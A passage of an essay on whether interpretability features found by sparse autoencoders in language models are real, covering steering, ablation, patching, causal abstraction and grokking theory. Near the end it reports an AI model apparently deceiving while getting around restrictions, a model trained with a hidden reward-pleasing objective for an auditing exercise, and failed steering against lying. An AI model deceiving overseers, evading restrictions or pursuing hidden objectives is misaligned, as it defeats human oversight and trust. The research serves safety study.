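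The results do not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents represent "noise or spurious correlations". A latent for commas could be a good feature yet carry no information about whether a review is positive. The method can also miss true discoveries, because it only limits false ones. That limit is only approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are zero most of the time.

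Passing the test is good evidence that a latent carries information about sentiment. But despite the paper's title, passing can't show whether the model uses that information, because the method never changes anything inside the model.

### Circles and curves

All these comparisons assume that a feature is a single direction, but some properties need more than one. Leask and colleagues cite earlier research that found that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around it. An autoencoder can give each day its own latent, or it can describe the whole circle with four latents pointing up, down, left and right. It needs four rather than two because strengths cannot be negative. The four can be rotated together through any angle and still describe the circle just as accurately, so no particular set of four is the right one.

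Seven separate latents are less arbitrary, but they don't show how the days are related. Moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. A network could use this regularity to work out dates, but someone with only a list of seven labels would not see it.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls the seven-latent solution "shattering" and the four-latent solution "compact capture". In real networks, Goodfire found something in between, which it calls "dilution". Each latent covers a stretch of a curve, and the stretches overlap. On a temperature curve, for example, a latent labelled for cold weather was active at one end and one labelled for extreme heat at the other. Goodfire then grouped latents by how their activity was related, looked at the shape each group formed, and found many curves in Llama 3.1 8B.

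These curves count against treating single latents as the natural units, but a whole curve could still be a natural unit. The curves may also explain some of the disagreement between runs with different random starts. If a property occupies a plane, two runs can divide the plane differently without either being wrong.

### When can features be recovered?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that the right set of directions is unique under some conditions. The network's activations must be exact sums of at most K features out of a total of M. The features' directions must be distinct enough that the features can be read back from the activation, and every combination of K features must occur, with strengths that vary independently. Under these conditions, no other exact description whose features can be read back in the same way has M directions and uses at most K features at once. Any such description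 needs at least K features at once on some inputs, and one with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K.

The coloured shapes do not meet the theorem's conditions, because no input is both red and blue, and "red" never appears without a shape. Nine combined latents can therefore describe each input with one latent, where the network uses two features, without contradicting the theorem. If colours and shapes varied independently, one combined latent per input would no longer be enough. The theorem therefore suggests training on data varied enough to separate the features.

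The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not show that real networks meet its conditions. But a second theorem supports the paper's prediction that autoencoders find the most common features first, if the researcher has chosen the right sparsity. A larger autoencoder should therefore keep the features a smaller one found. The paper compares training larger autoencoders to building larger particle accelerators.

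Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. In an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was usually 0% and never above 15%. Some general features disappeared in a larger autoencoder and then came back in a still larger one.

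These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues if the common features recur at every size and the rest vary. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. This recurrence is the best evidence that some latents are natural units. The evidence is weaker for deception, which is probably rare in most training text, so a latent for it might be among those that recur least reliably.

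Some of the disagreement may also come from the autoencoder being a crude instrument. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, draw on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a limited number of measurements. If at most K of N features are active, a layer needs roughly

K × ln(N/K)

dimensions, multiplied by some constant, for one to recover their strengths. With a million features and 50 active at a time, this is 50 × ln(20,000), or about 500. Large models have layers with thousands of dimensions, so there seems to be enough room.

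But this result assumes one already knows the directions and can search for the best combination of features. A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions, and its encoder makes only one pass, a multiplication followed by a simple rule. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery. They suggest this might explain why different runs disagree.

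Other theorems guarantee success in more restricted cases. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an ordinary autoencoder can recover every feature when almost no two are ever active together. Similarly, interference among the three arrows in two dimensions caused no errors as long as only one feature was present. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves recovery for a modified training method, assuming the data follow a particular statistical model. All these theorems support the claim that researchers could find a network's natural units if it has them, but they don't show that it has any.

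### Other networks and other maps

Evidence from several networks supports a different claim, that a feature is not an accident of one training run. Ghosh and colleagues cite research showing that autoencoders for different language models find features that span similar spaces. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition can hide such similarities. For example, two networks might store the same three features along different directions, so comparing individual neurons would make the networks look unrelated.

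But similar spaces are weaker evidence than similar directions, because the same space can be divided in many ways. Part of the similarity may also come from the text, since two networks that process the same sentences carry information about the same words, even if they are untrained.

Someone could also reply that analyses don't need to agree. A map of a country and a map of one of its cities can both be accurate, although only one shows the streets. Williams and colleagues take a similar view and do not expect a network to have a single correct division. This reply works well for autoencoders of different sizes. If a small one has a latent for mathematics and a large one has a latent for algebra, both labels can be right, and both kinds of information are present.

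The comparison with maps works less well for two autoencoders of the same size that find different features because they started from different random values. Their features are more like a city's postal and police districts, which cover the same streets but have different boundaries. Both sets of districts can be useful to a researcher, but a letter's route depends only on the postal districts. If a network's computation also depends on one particular set of features, an autoencoder could reproduce the network's activations perfectly and still have found a different set.

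## Does changing a feature show that the model uses it?

To test whether a network uses a feature, a researcher can change the feature and see whether the network behaves differently. Hacking would have approved of this test, but engineers can also manipulate holes in a semiconductor, so a successful change doesn't settle what kind of thing was changed. What the researcher can conclude also depends on how they make the change.

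Steering means adding a direction to an activation, or turning up a latent. Suppose adding an "Arabic" direction makes a model answer English questions in Arabic. The direction is enough to cause Arabic answers, but it might not be what normally causes them. A driver can start a car by rolling it downhill in gear, but normally uses the starter motor.

Ablation means removing a direction or a latent. If the model can then no longer answer in Arabic, it needed what was removed, at least for the prompts in the experiment. But the removal may have damaged the model in general, so a good experiment also includes removing something else of similar size for comparison. If removing the original direction or latent changes nothing, the model may have a backup.

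A more specific test, called activation patching or an interchange intervention, is to copy an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes saving an activation while a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation probably carries the landmark's location, because merely damaging the model's processing would be unlikely to produce that particular wrong answer.

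### A number the network ignores

Suppose one layer of a network passes on two numbers, (a, b). The activation is (1, 0) for every Arabic text and (−1, 0) for every English text. The later layers use only b, and their score for continuing in Arabic equals b.

A probe that reads *a* will identify the language every time. But the later layers multiply *a* by zero, so increasing it to 100, removing it, or replacing it with its value from another text has no effect. If the network uses information about the language, it must get that information from something other than *a*.

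Real networks can contain ignored numbers like this. A layer usually has more neurons than there are positions in the activation they add to, so some patterns across the neurons cancel out and have no effect on anything later.

### Waking an idle pathway

In this example b is idle. It is 0 for both languages, but it would affect the output if something changed it. Swapping part of an activation can do that by accident. We can describe both activations using two diagonals:

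Arabic: (1, 0) = ½ × (1, 1) + ½ × (1, −1),

English: (−1, 0) = −½ × (1, 1) − ½ × (1, −1).

Now run the network on an English text and copy in the amount of one diagonal, or both, from an Arabic text.

| Copied from the Arabic text | Resulting activation | Score for Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Amount of (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Amount of (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Both, which is the whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

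Copying the amount of (1, 1) makes the network more likely to continue in Arabic, so this diagonal looks like an Arabic feature. But copying the whole activation has no effect. The diagonal combines two numbers. One differs between the languages but doesn't affect the output, while the other affects the output but is the same in both languages. Copying only the diagonal has an effect because it changes this second number, which copying the whole activation leaves unchanged.

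A researcher could easily end up with this diagonal. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output in the intended way. In the example, swapping along a direction at an angle θ to the first axis raises the score by sin 2θ, which is largest on the misleading diagonal, at 45 degrees.

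Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model. The model's task was to complete sentences that mention two people. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that held up under further experiments, so the method can succeed.

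Some researchers dispute that these pathways are idle. A layer could contain two genuine signals that normally cancel each other out, which would look the same in this experiment. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because it would have to be true of a great many layers.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of swapping part of an activation with the effect of swapping all of it, a check that works in either case. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as 1 and −1 add up to 0 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an effect in the opposite direction.

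On film reviews, swapping one learned direction in a small Qwen model moved its preference between "great" and "terrible" three times as far as swapping the entire final activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of making the effect as large as possible, and most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily better evidence that someone has found the right feature.

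### From the Golden Gate Bridge to coffee

In the best-known steering experiment, from May 2024, Anthropic turned up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day. In the same research, turning up a latent for transit infrastructure changed the model's advice on getting to a nearby shop from "walk" to "walk across the bridge".

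Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce this kind of result with Llama 3.1 8B and public autoencoders for all 32 of its layers. They found a latent in layer 18 that was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was stronger when the text was more closely related to coffee. The unmodified model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it completed the sentence with coffee when they turned the latent up.

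They also steered in the opposite direction, using a prompt about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. The model normally answered "100% Arabica coffee", but when steered it answered "100% natural" and then described a health product. This differs slightly from ablation, because subtracting too much can push an activation past the point where the latent is absent.

So the basic results held up, but they were sensitive to several choices:

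- **Layer.** Steering worked best in the middle of the network. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had little effect.
- **Strength.** A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5 and "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. At 8 the grammar began to break down.
- **Context.** A latent labelled for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

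Some latents had the wrong label. One labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", and steering against it made the model write "casket" instead. The experiment was useful here because its result fit the latent's activity and not its label, which suggests that the latent represents the letters "coff".

Ronge and colleagues present selected examples without success rates, and some of their failures may be due to chance. For instance, slightly turning up a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase produced tennis. The model was choosing its words partly at random, and they used one fixed random seed, so almost any small disturbance could have led to a different sport. Repeating each experiment with many seeds, and with unrelated latents for comparison, would show which failures are due to chance.

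### Removing latents

Cho, Wu and colleagues tested ablation on a large scale in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026). They studied latents that respond to a single word, since it is fairly clear what such a latent should do. They subtracted one latent's contribution from the activation and measured how much this lowered the model's score for that word as the next word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven pairings of a model with a set of autoencoders, removing the latent lowered the score significantly more than removing other latents with similar activity did.

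The model did only slightly worse without most of these latents. Removing a latent for an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.063 on average. If the other scores stay the same, this multiplies the word's odds by e^−0.063, or about 0.94. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which multiplies the odds by about 0.59.

The results also varied between families of autoencoders. With LlamaScope, the word stayed within about twice its original rank among the candidates 96–98% of the time, as though other latents were compensating. With GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models, it did so 62–71% of the time. These families analyse different language models, which could explain the difference, but two families that analyse the same model, Gemma 3 1B, also differed (91% and 68%). Whether a latent seems necessary therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the activation.

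In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied latents that match a concept's direction but are never active when the concept is present. Bal calls them causally inert, because removing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing. Bal searched one layer of GPT-2 Small for latents matching 83 concepts. Only seven matched well enough, and one of the seven was inert. The paper reports this as 14%, but with a sample of seven, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to over 50%. Bal also had to estimate each concept's direction from eight sentences with the concept and eight without it.

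Bal's experiments on a small artificial network are more informative because they show how inert latents can arise. In superposition, a network can store two features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An autoencoder may learn one latent for both, with the direction (1, 0). When the second feature is present, the encoder computes −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The latent therefore never responds to the second feature, even though their directions lie along the same line.

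Steering still works if a researcher sets the latent to −1 by hand, because the decoder then produces (−1, 0), which is the second feature. In one such case, steering moved the intended feature 310 times as much as it moved the others on average, while ablation had no effect. The network represents the second feature, so the inert latent is a fault of the autoencoder. Anyone who used that latent to monitor the feature would miss it every time.

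### Comparing steering with simpler methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets 0.

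Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165, lower than a much older method that takes the average activation with the concept and subtracts the average without it. The table compares the methods' steering scores with their scores for detecting a concept. A detection score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
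|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by its accuracy on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing latents by accuracy made them far better detectors but no better for steering. The probes were among the best detectors and the worst at steering. A direction that detects a concept well often produces it poorly, as in the example of the ignored number.

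Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which often describe particular words when the latent may represent something more abstract. The comparison is evidence against using latents to control models. It is weaker evidence about whether models use them, since a prompt can work well without revealing anything about which parts of the network respond to it.

### Known and unknown names

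Features that affect whether a model admits ignorance are a more convincing case. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In all four categories, one latent was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones.

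They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Turning up the "unknown" latent made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and it even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the "known" latent had a smaller effect overall, but it could make the model invent an answer, such as a date of birth for a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

For the ablation, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, fetch facts from the position of a name in the text. Turning up the "unknown" latent made these heads attend less to the name, which probably explains how the direction works.

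The steering was about twice the size of the whole activation, so its effect might not reflect how the model normally works. But Ferrando and colleagues compared it with steering ten random latents at the same strength, and the ablation doesn't have this problem. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also swapped whole activations between prompts about known and unknown names, but swapping only the latent's value would have tested its role better. Still, steering, ablation and a plausible mechanism all support the same interpretation, and together they are much better evidence than a label and a striking demonstration.

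### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends swapping from single features to whole computations. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the central idea as the network and algorithm having "the same counterfactual behavior".

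Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test this, we run it on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and save the part of the activation that we think stores S. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the same part of the activation with the saved one. If we are right, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. The network would be unlikely to give 12 by accident, because the ordinary answers are 15 and 6. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer.

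The result depends on how researchers match variables to parts of the network. The match is usually obvious for inputs and outputs, but *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* explains that researchers have to discover the match for anything in between and verify it by experiment.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that this leaves too much freedom. It proves that a mapping between a network and an algorithm always exists if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. It also reports that researchers can learn such mappings in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task.

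A mapping can perform a computation that the layer being studied does not. Suppose that layer only stores x, y and z, and a later layer adds them. We can relabel the stored numbers as (x + y, y, z), which loses no information. For the input (1, 2, 3), this gives (3, 2, 3). Replacing the first entry with 9 gives (9, 2, 3), which corresponds to x = 7, y = 2 and z = 3. The later layer adds these and gets 12, as the algorithm predicts. The test succeeds even though our relabelling, not the layer, added x and y.

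Philosophers have faced a similar problem with computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock carries out every finite computation, given enough freedom in choosing the mapping. A common reply is that the mapping must also hold for other inputs the system could have received. That reply is not enough here, because causal abstraction already tests something like this.

A better reply is to restrict the mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three kinds of mapping, which match variables to neurons directly, to linear combinations of neurons, or to anything a second neural network can compute. Allowing only linear combinations assumes that features are directions, which is part of what the test was supposed to help decide. The relabelling of x, y and z was also linear, so this restriction doesn't remove the problem entirely.

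Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random parameters, as they do for autoencoders. If the search finds the algorithm there too, the mapping is probably performing the computation. A successful match is good evidence only if the mapping is too simple to do that. The comparison with swapping a whole activation helps to catch exaggerated effects. Researchers can also look for the weights that carry out each step, which in the example would show that the addition happens in the later layer.

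### Claims and evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their experiments support. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's scale of association, intervention and counterfactuals. An activation that predicts when a model will refuse a request is associated with refusal. If changing the activation makes the model refuse more often, the intervention has an effect, but this does not show that researchers have found "the" refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as whether the model would have refused one harmful request if a certain activation had been different.

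In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues blame loose terminology more than unreliable findings.

They consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. Such claims are easier to test in networks than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation, while a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. The difficulty is deciding what the change should be. To test what a model would have done without representing deception, a researcher could set the relevant latent to zero, to its average value or to its value on an honest prompt, and the three choices might give different answers.

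This matters for safety. For example, Anthropic concluded that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview were aware of being deceptive when they tried to get around restrictions. It based this conclusion on observing features, not on changing them through steering, ablation or swapping, so the conclusion is an association on Pearl's scale.

The association may be enough to justify a closer look at a transcript, but it does not show that the features helped to cause the concealment. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to use steering to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying and failed, which is a reason not to assume that the features played a causal role. One could test this by replaying such an episode with the features' values replaced by those from a similar episode in which the model was open about what it had done. If the model then admitted to getting around the restriction, and swapping unrelated features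 did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the features contributed to the concealment.

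## Is there a theory that predicts features independently?

QCD predicted quark behavior that no one had yet measured, including how slowly scaling would fail at higher energies. A comparable theory of features would predict which features training will produce from a network's design and training data. Researchers could then look inside the network to check the prediction. A sparse autoencoder can't make such predictions, because it needs the network's activations to find its latents.

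*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential paper from Anthropic, considers defining a feature as a property that a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. To apply this definition to a network, we would have to know what larger networks would do. A theory should predict this, but no general theory does. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the theory of deep learning as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. Good theories do exist for a few special cases, and the best of them concern arithmetic.

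### Addition on a clock

Modular addition starts again from zero whenever the total reaches some number P, just as five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 with P = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

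The network had learned to place each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines them for the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

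For the right answer, the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. One circle would not be enough in practice, because with k = 1 the wrong answer next to the right one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, presumably because the rest was left over from memorising. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

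This is much better evidence than most features have. The waves are present, the network uses them, and the trigonometry explains why it needs them. But the researchers found the waves by analyzing a trained network, so they did not predict them in advance.

The account did lead to predictions about training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) starts from the fact that memorising more pairs takes larger weights, while the wave method needs weights of the same size for any number of pairs. Training penalises large weights, so it should favour the wave method if there are enough pairs. A network that has already learned the wave method should therefore go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough set. The researchers tried this, and the network lost its ability to add new pairs.

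Researchers who know the algorithm can also easily see more of it in a network than is there. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) took the positions of the waves from networks that were right only 0.40% of the time, put them into idealised networks, and got 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that training sharpens an algorithm that was already there. The result shows that the positions were there, but the researchers supplied the rest of the algorithm, and the original networks weren't carrying it out successfully.

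### Predicting the waves before training

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the training data to explain why training produces waves. If the first number is always 3, every second number b goes with the answer b + 3, so the data amount to a shift by three places. Waves are special because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. Without needing to assume that waves had anything to do with addition, Wang and colleagues show that each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others early in training, in a two-layer network whose weights start out small.

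The same method gave them a prediction for a different task, called XOR, which adds binary numbers without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0 in each position. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6. Here the patterns that take the place of waves have only two values. One chooses some of the binary digits and lets h(n) be +1 if an even number of those digits of n are 1, and −1 otherwise. These patterns obey

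h(a XOR b) = h(a) × h(b),

which does the job of the trigonometric identities. Wang and colleagues predicted that weights trained on XOR would take these shapes. They then trained a network on the numbers 0 to 63, and the neurons that grew during training did.

The theory can also predict something about single neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the frequencies in each neuron compete, and that the one that happens to start out largest and best aligned wins. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the winners for a network of 50 neurons with P = 7. About half of the neurons settled on a frequency, and a simplified set of equations with the same starting values predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are only three possible frequencies when P = 7.

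The mathematics also accounts for a less obvious detail. Suppose a neuron adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), where φ is the amount by which its wave is shifted, and squares the result. Since

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B),

the square contains cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The wave that this neuron adds to the output should therefore have a shift of 2φ to line up with it. In the trained networks that He and colleagues examined, the output shift was almost exactly twice the input shift.

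Researchers can also use theory to decide where to look for features. Earlier work on modular multiplication had concluded that networks need every frequency, which made the learned solution seem much messier than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) turned multiplication into addition by writing numbers as powers. With P = 113, 9 × 27 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. In powers of 3, this is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, so the exponents add. Nguyen listed the numbers in order of their exponents and looked for waves again. Only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. Someone without the theory could have examined the same network and concluded that it had no simple features.

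These are real predictions, but they concern very small networks and tasks with exact mathematical rules. Even there, the mechanism can vary. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80% of training runs, with different frequencies each time. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks learned different circuits for addition when the training settings changed, and proposes that these circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm.

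*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that large language models represent numbers on a helix, with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Those periods make sense for a model that learned from numbers written in base ten. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found similar waves in many systems, including old word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. Only some of these systems cleanly encoded the remainders that modular arithmetic needs. So a wave in a large model doesn't by itself show that the model has learned the clock method.

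### Geometry from sparsity

*Toy Models of Superposition* predicts how a network will arrange its features when it has more features than neurons. The researchers invented a set of features, then trained small networks to compress them into a smaller layer and reconstruct them.

In the simplest case there are two features and one neuron. Suppose each feature is present with probability p and, when present, has a strength anywhere from 0 to 1. The network could store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average for the second. Its average squared error would be

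p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it could store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. This causes no error unless both are present, in which case they partly cancel. The average error is then

p²/3.

The second arrangement is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If each feature is present 5% of the time, its error is about 19 times smaller. The paper's more general calculation lets one feature matter more than the other, and its results agreed well with what trained networks did.

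When five features were always present, a network with two neurons kept two of them at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Larger networks also formed triangles and tetrahedra. The researchers explained many of these shapes only after seeing them, by comparing the features to charges that repel each other on a sphere.

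The theory takes the features and their sparsity as given, which is a serious limitation. It is like a theory of how quarks combine that doesn't predict which quarks exist. In a real language model, nobody has an independent list of the features or knows how often each one is present.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of basic features has a similar gap. It makes testable predictions about autoencoders, but it can't predict whether a model will have a feature for deception. They predicted, for example, that a general feature might disappear as autoencoders get larger and then return in even larger ones. This happened with a latent for words beginning with "a". But the latent no longer disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents at once as the largest had, so the original limit may simply have been too strict.

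### From text statistics to large models

A theory that starts from text comes closer to predicting which features a language model will have. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) begins with how often words appear near each other. How often the names of two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. January and March appear together about as often as June and August, once we adjust for how common each word is. Shifting every month forward by one therefore leaves the statistics nearly unchanged, and this symmetry leads to waves for the same reason as in modular addition.

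If a month sits at the angle θ in the year, its predicted coordinates are

a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …

where

aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)),

and σ describes how slowly the months' association fades as they get further apart. The first pair has the largest coefficient and traces a circle. The later pairs add ripples. Karkada and colleagues compared this shape with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of a large language model, and found good agreement in both. For historical years, which don't repeat, the theory predicts an open curve, and they found that too.

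They also removed from the Wikipedia statistics how often months appear near each other. The months, excluding May because the word has other meanings, still formed a circle in the right order. They could do so because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" appears more often near August. The circle therefore reflects seasonal patterns throughout the text, not just people's tendency to list the months in order.

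This is probably the closest thing to a successful advance prediction of a feature in a large model. It derives a definite shape from the data, and the prediction matches different kinds of model. But the proofs cover only word embeddings. Language models also adjust their representations to the context, and Karkada and colleagues say they have no theory of this. The theory alone also doesn't show that a model uses the circle, although they cite separate evidence that models use such waves for arithmetic.

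*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces attention, the part of a transformer language model that moves information between words, with its average effect over a large body of text. Early in training, this replacement does not harm the model's performance. The averages also predict much of how a word's typical representation changes from layer to layer, but not how a model responds to a particular context.

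Deception depends heavily on context. The same sentence can be a lie in one conversation and true in another. Time and place have a simple geometry that a theorist can use, but nobody has found a comparable symmetry for deception. The theory is therefore strongest for features like time and place, which matter least for safety.

### Planned rhymes and hidden objectives

Researchers have used features in large models to make some correct predictions without a general theory. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

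If the model was planning its rhyme, changing these features at the line break should change the end of the line and the words leading up to it. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". They had extracted the features by training transcoders on ordinary text, a procedure that wasn't designed to find plans. They had also expected the model not to plan ahead.

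A feature found in one setting explained what happened in another, which is the kind of success that made Zweig believe in his aces. But this was a selected case, and the same researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In a second experiment from the same month, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever the automated scorers used in training would supposedly rate highly, even when this made its answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because its training data included invented documents describing the scorers as giving such recipes higher ratings. Four teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to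 the model, failed.

Only the organisers knew the answer, so the teams could not bias their analysis towards it. Luis Alvarez had suggested hiding a number in the data from the Stanford quark search for the same reason. But sparse autoencoders were only one of the methods the successful teams used, and searching the training data also helped a lot. The organisers had also taught the model its objective partly through documents that described it in words. An objective that a model picked up by accident might not match a concept people have a name for.

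### Simple probes on new data

If latents are a network's natural units, a classifier built from a few of them should do better on unfamiliar data than a probe. A probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones, and a classifier limited to a few real features has fewer accidental patterns to use.

Researchers have tested this, and it mostly hasn't worked. At Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on kinds of request missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. Classifiers built from an autoencoder's latents did worse, and even those with enough latents to fit the training data fell behind on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only part of the gap.

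Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025, using 113 datasets. They looked at cases where latents ought to help, such as when there were few examples, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

These results are evidence against treating latents as natural units, but weaker evidence against features in general. An autoencoder may miss a feature or split it among several latents, and the probe's success on new data suggests that the model represents harmfulness in some fairly simple way. When a prediction failed, physicists also had to decide whether the fault lay with the idea of quarks or with the apparatus, but they had a theory to help them decide, and interpretability researchers usually have no such theory.

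### Quarks and features compared

Several writers have compared features with particles, usually in passing, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) names quarks among the unobservable things scientists use in their theories, and says networks may learn to represent such things from data without being told about them. Neither comparison implies that features have the same kind of support as quarks. The table lists the main differences.

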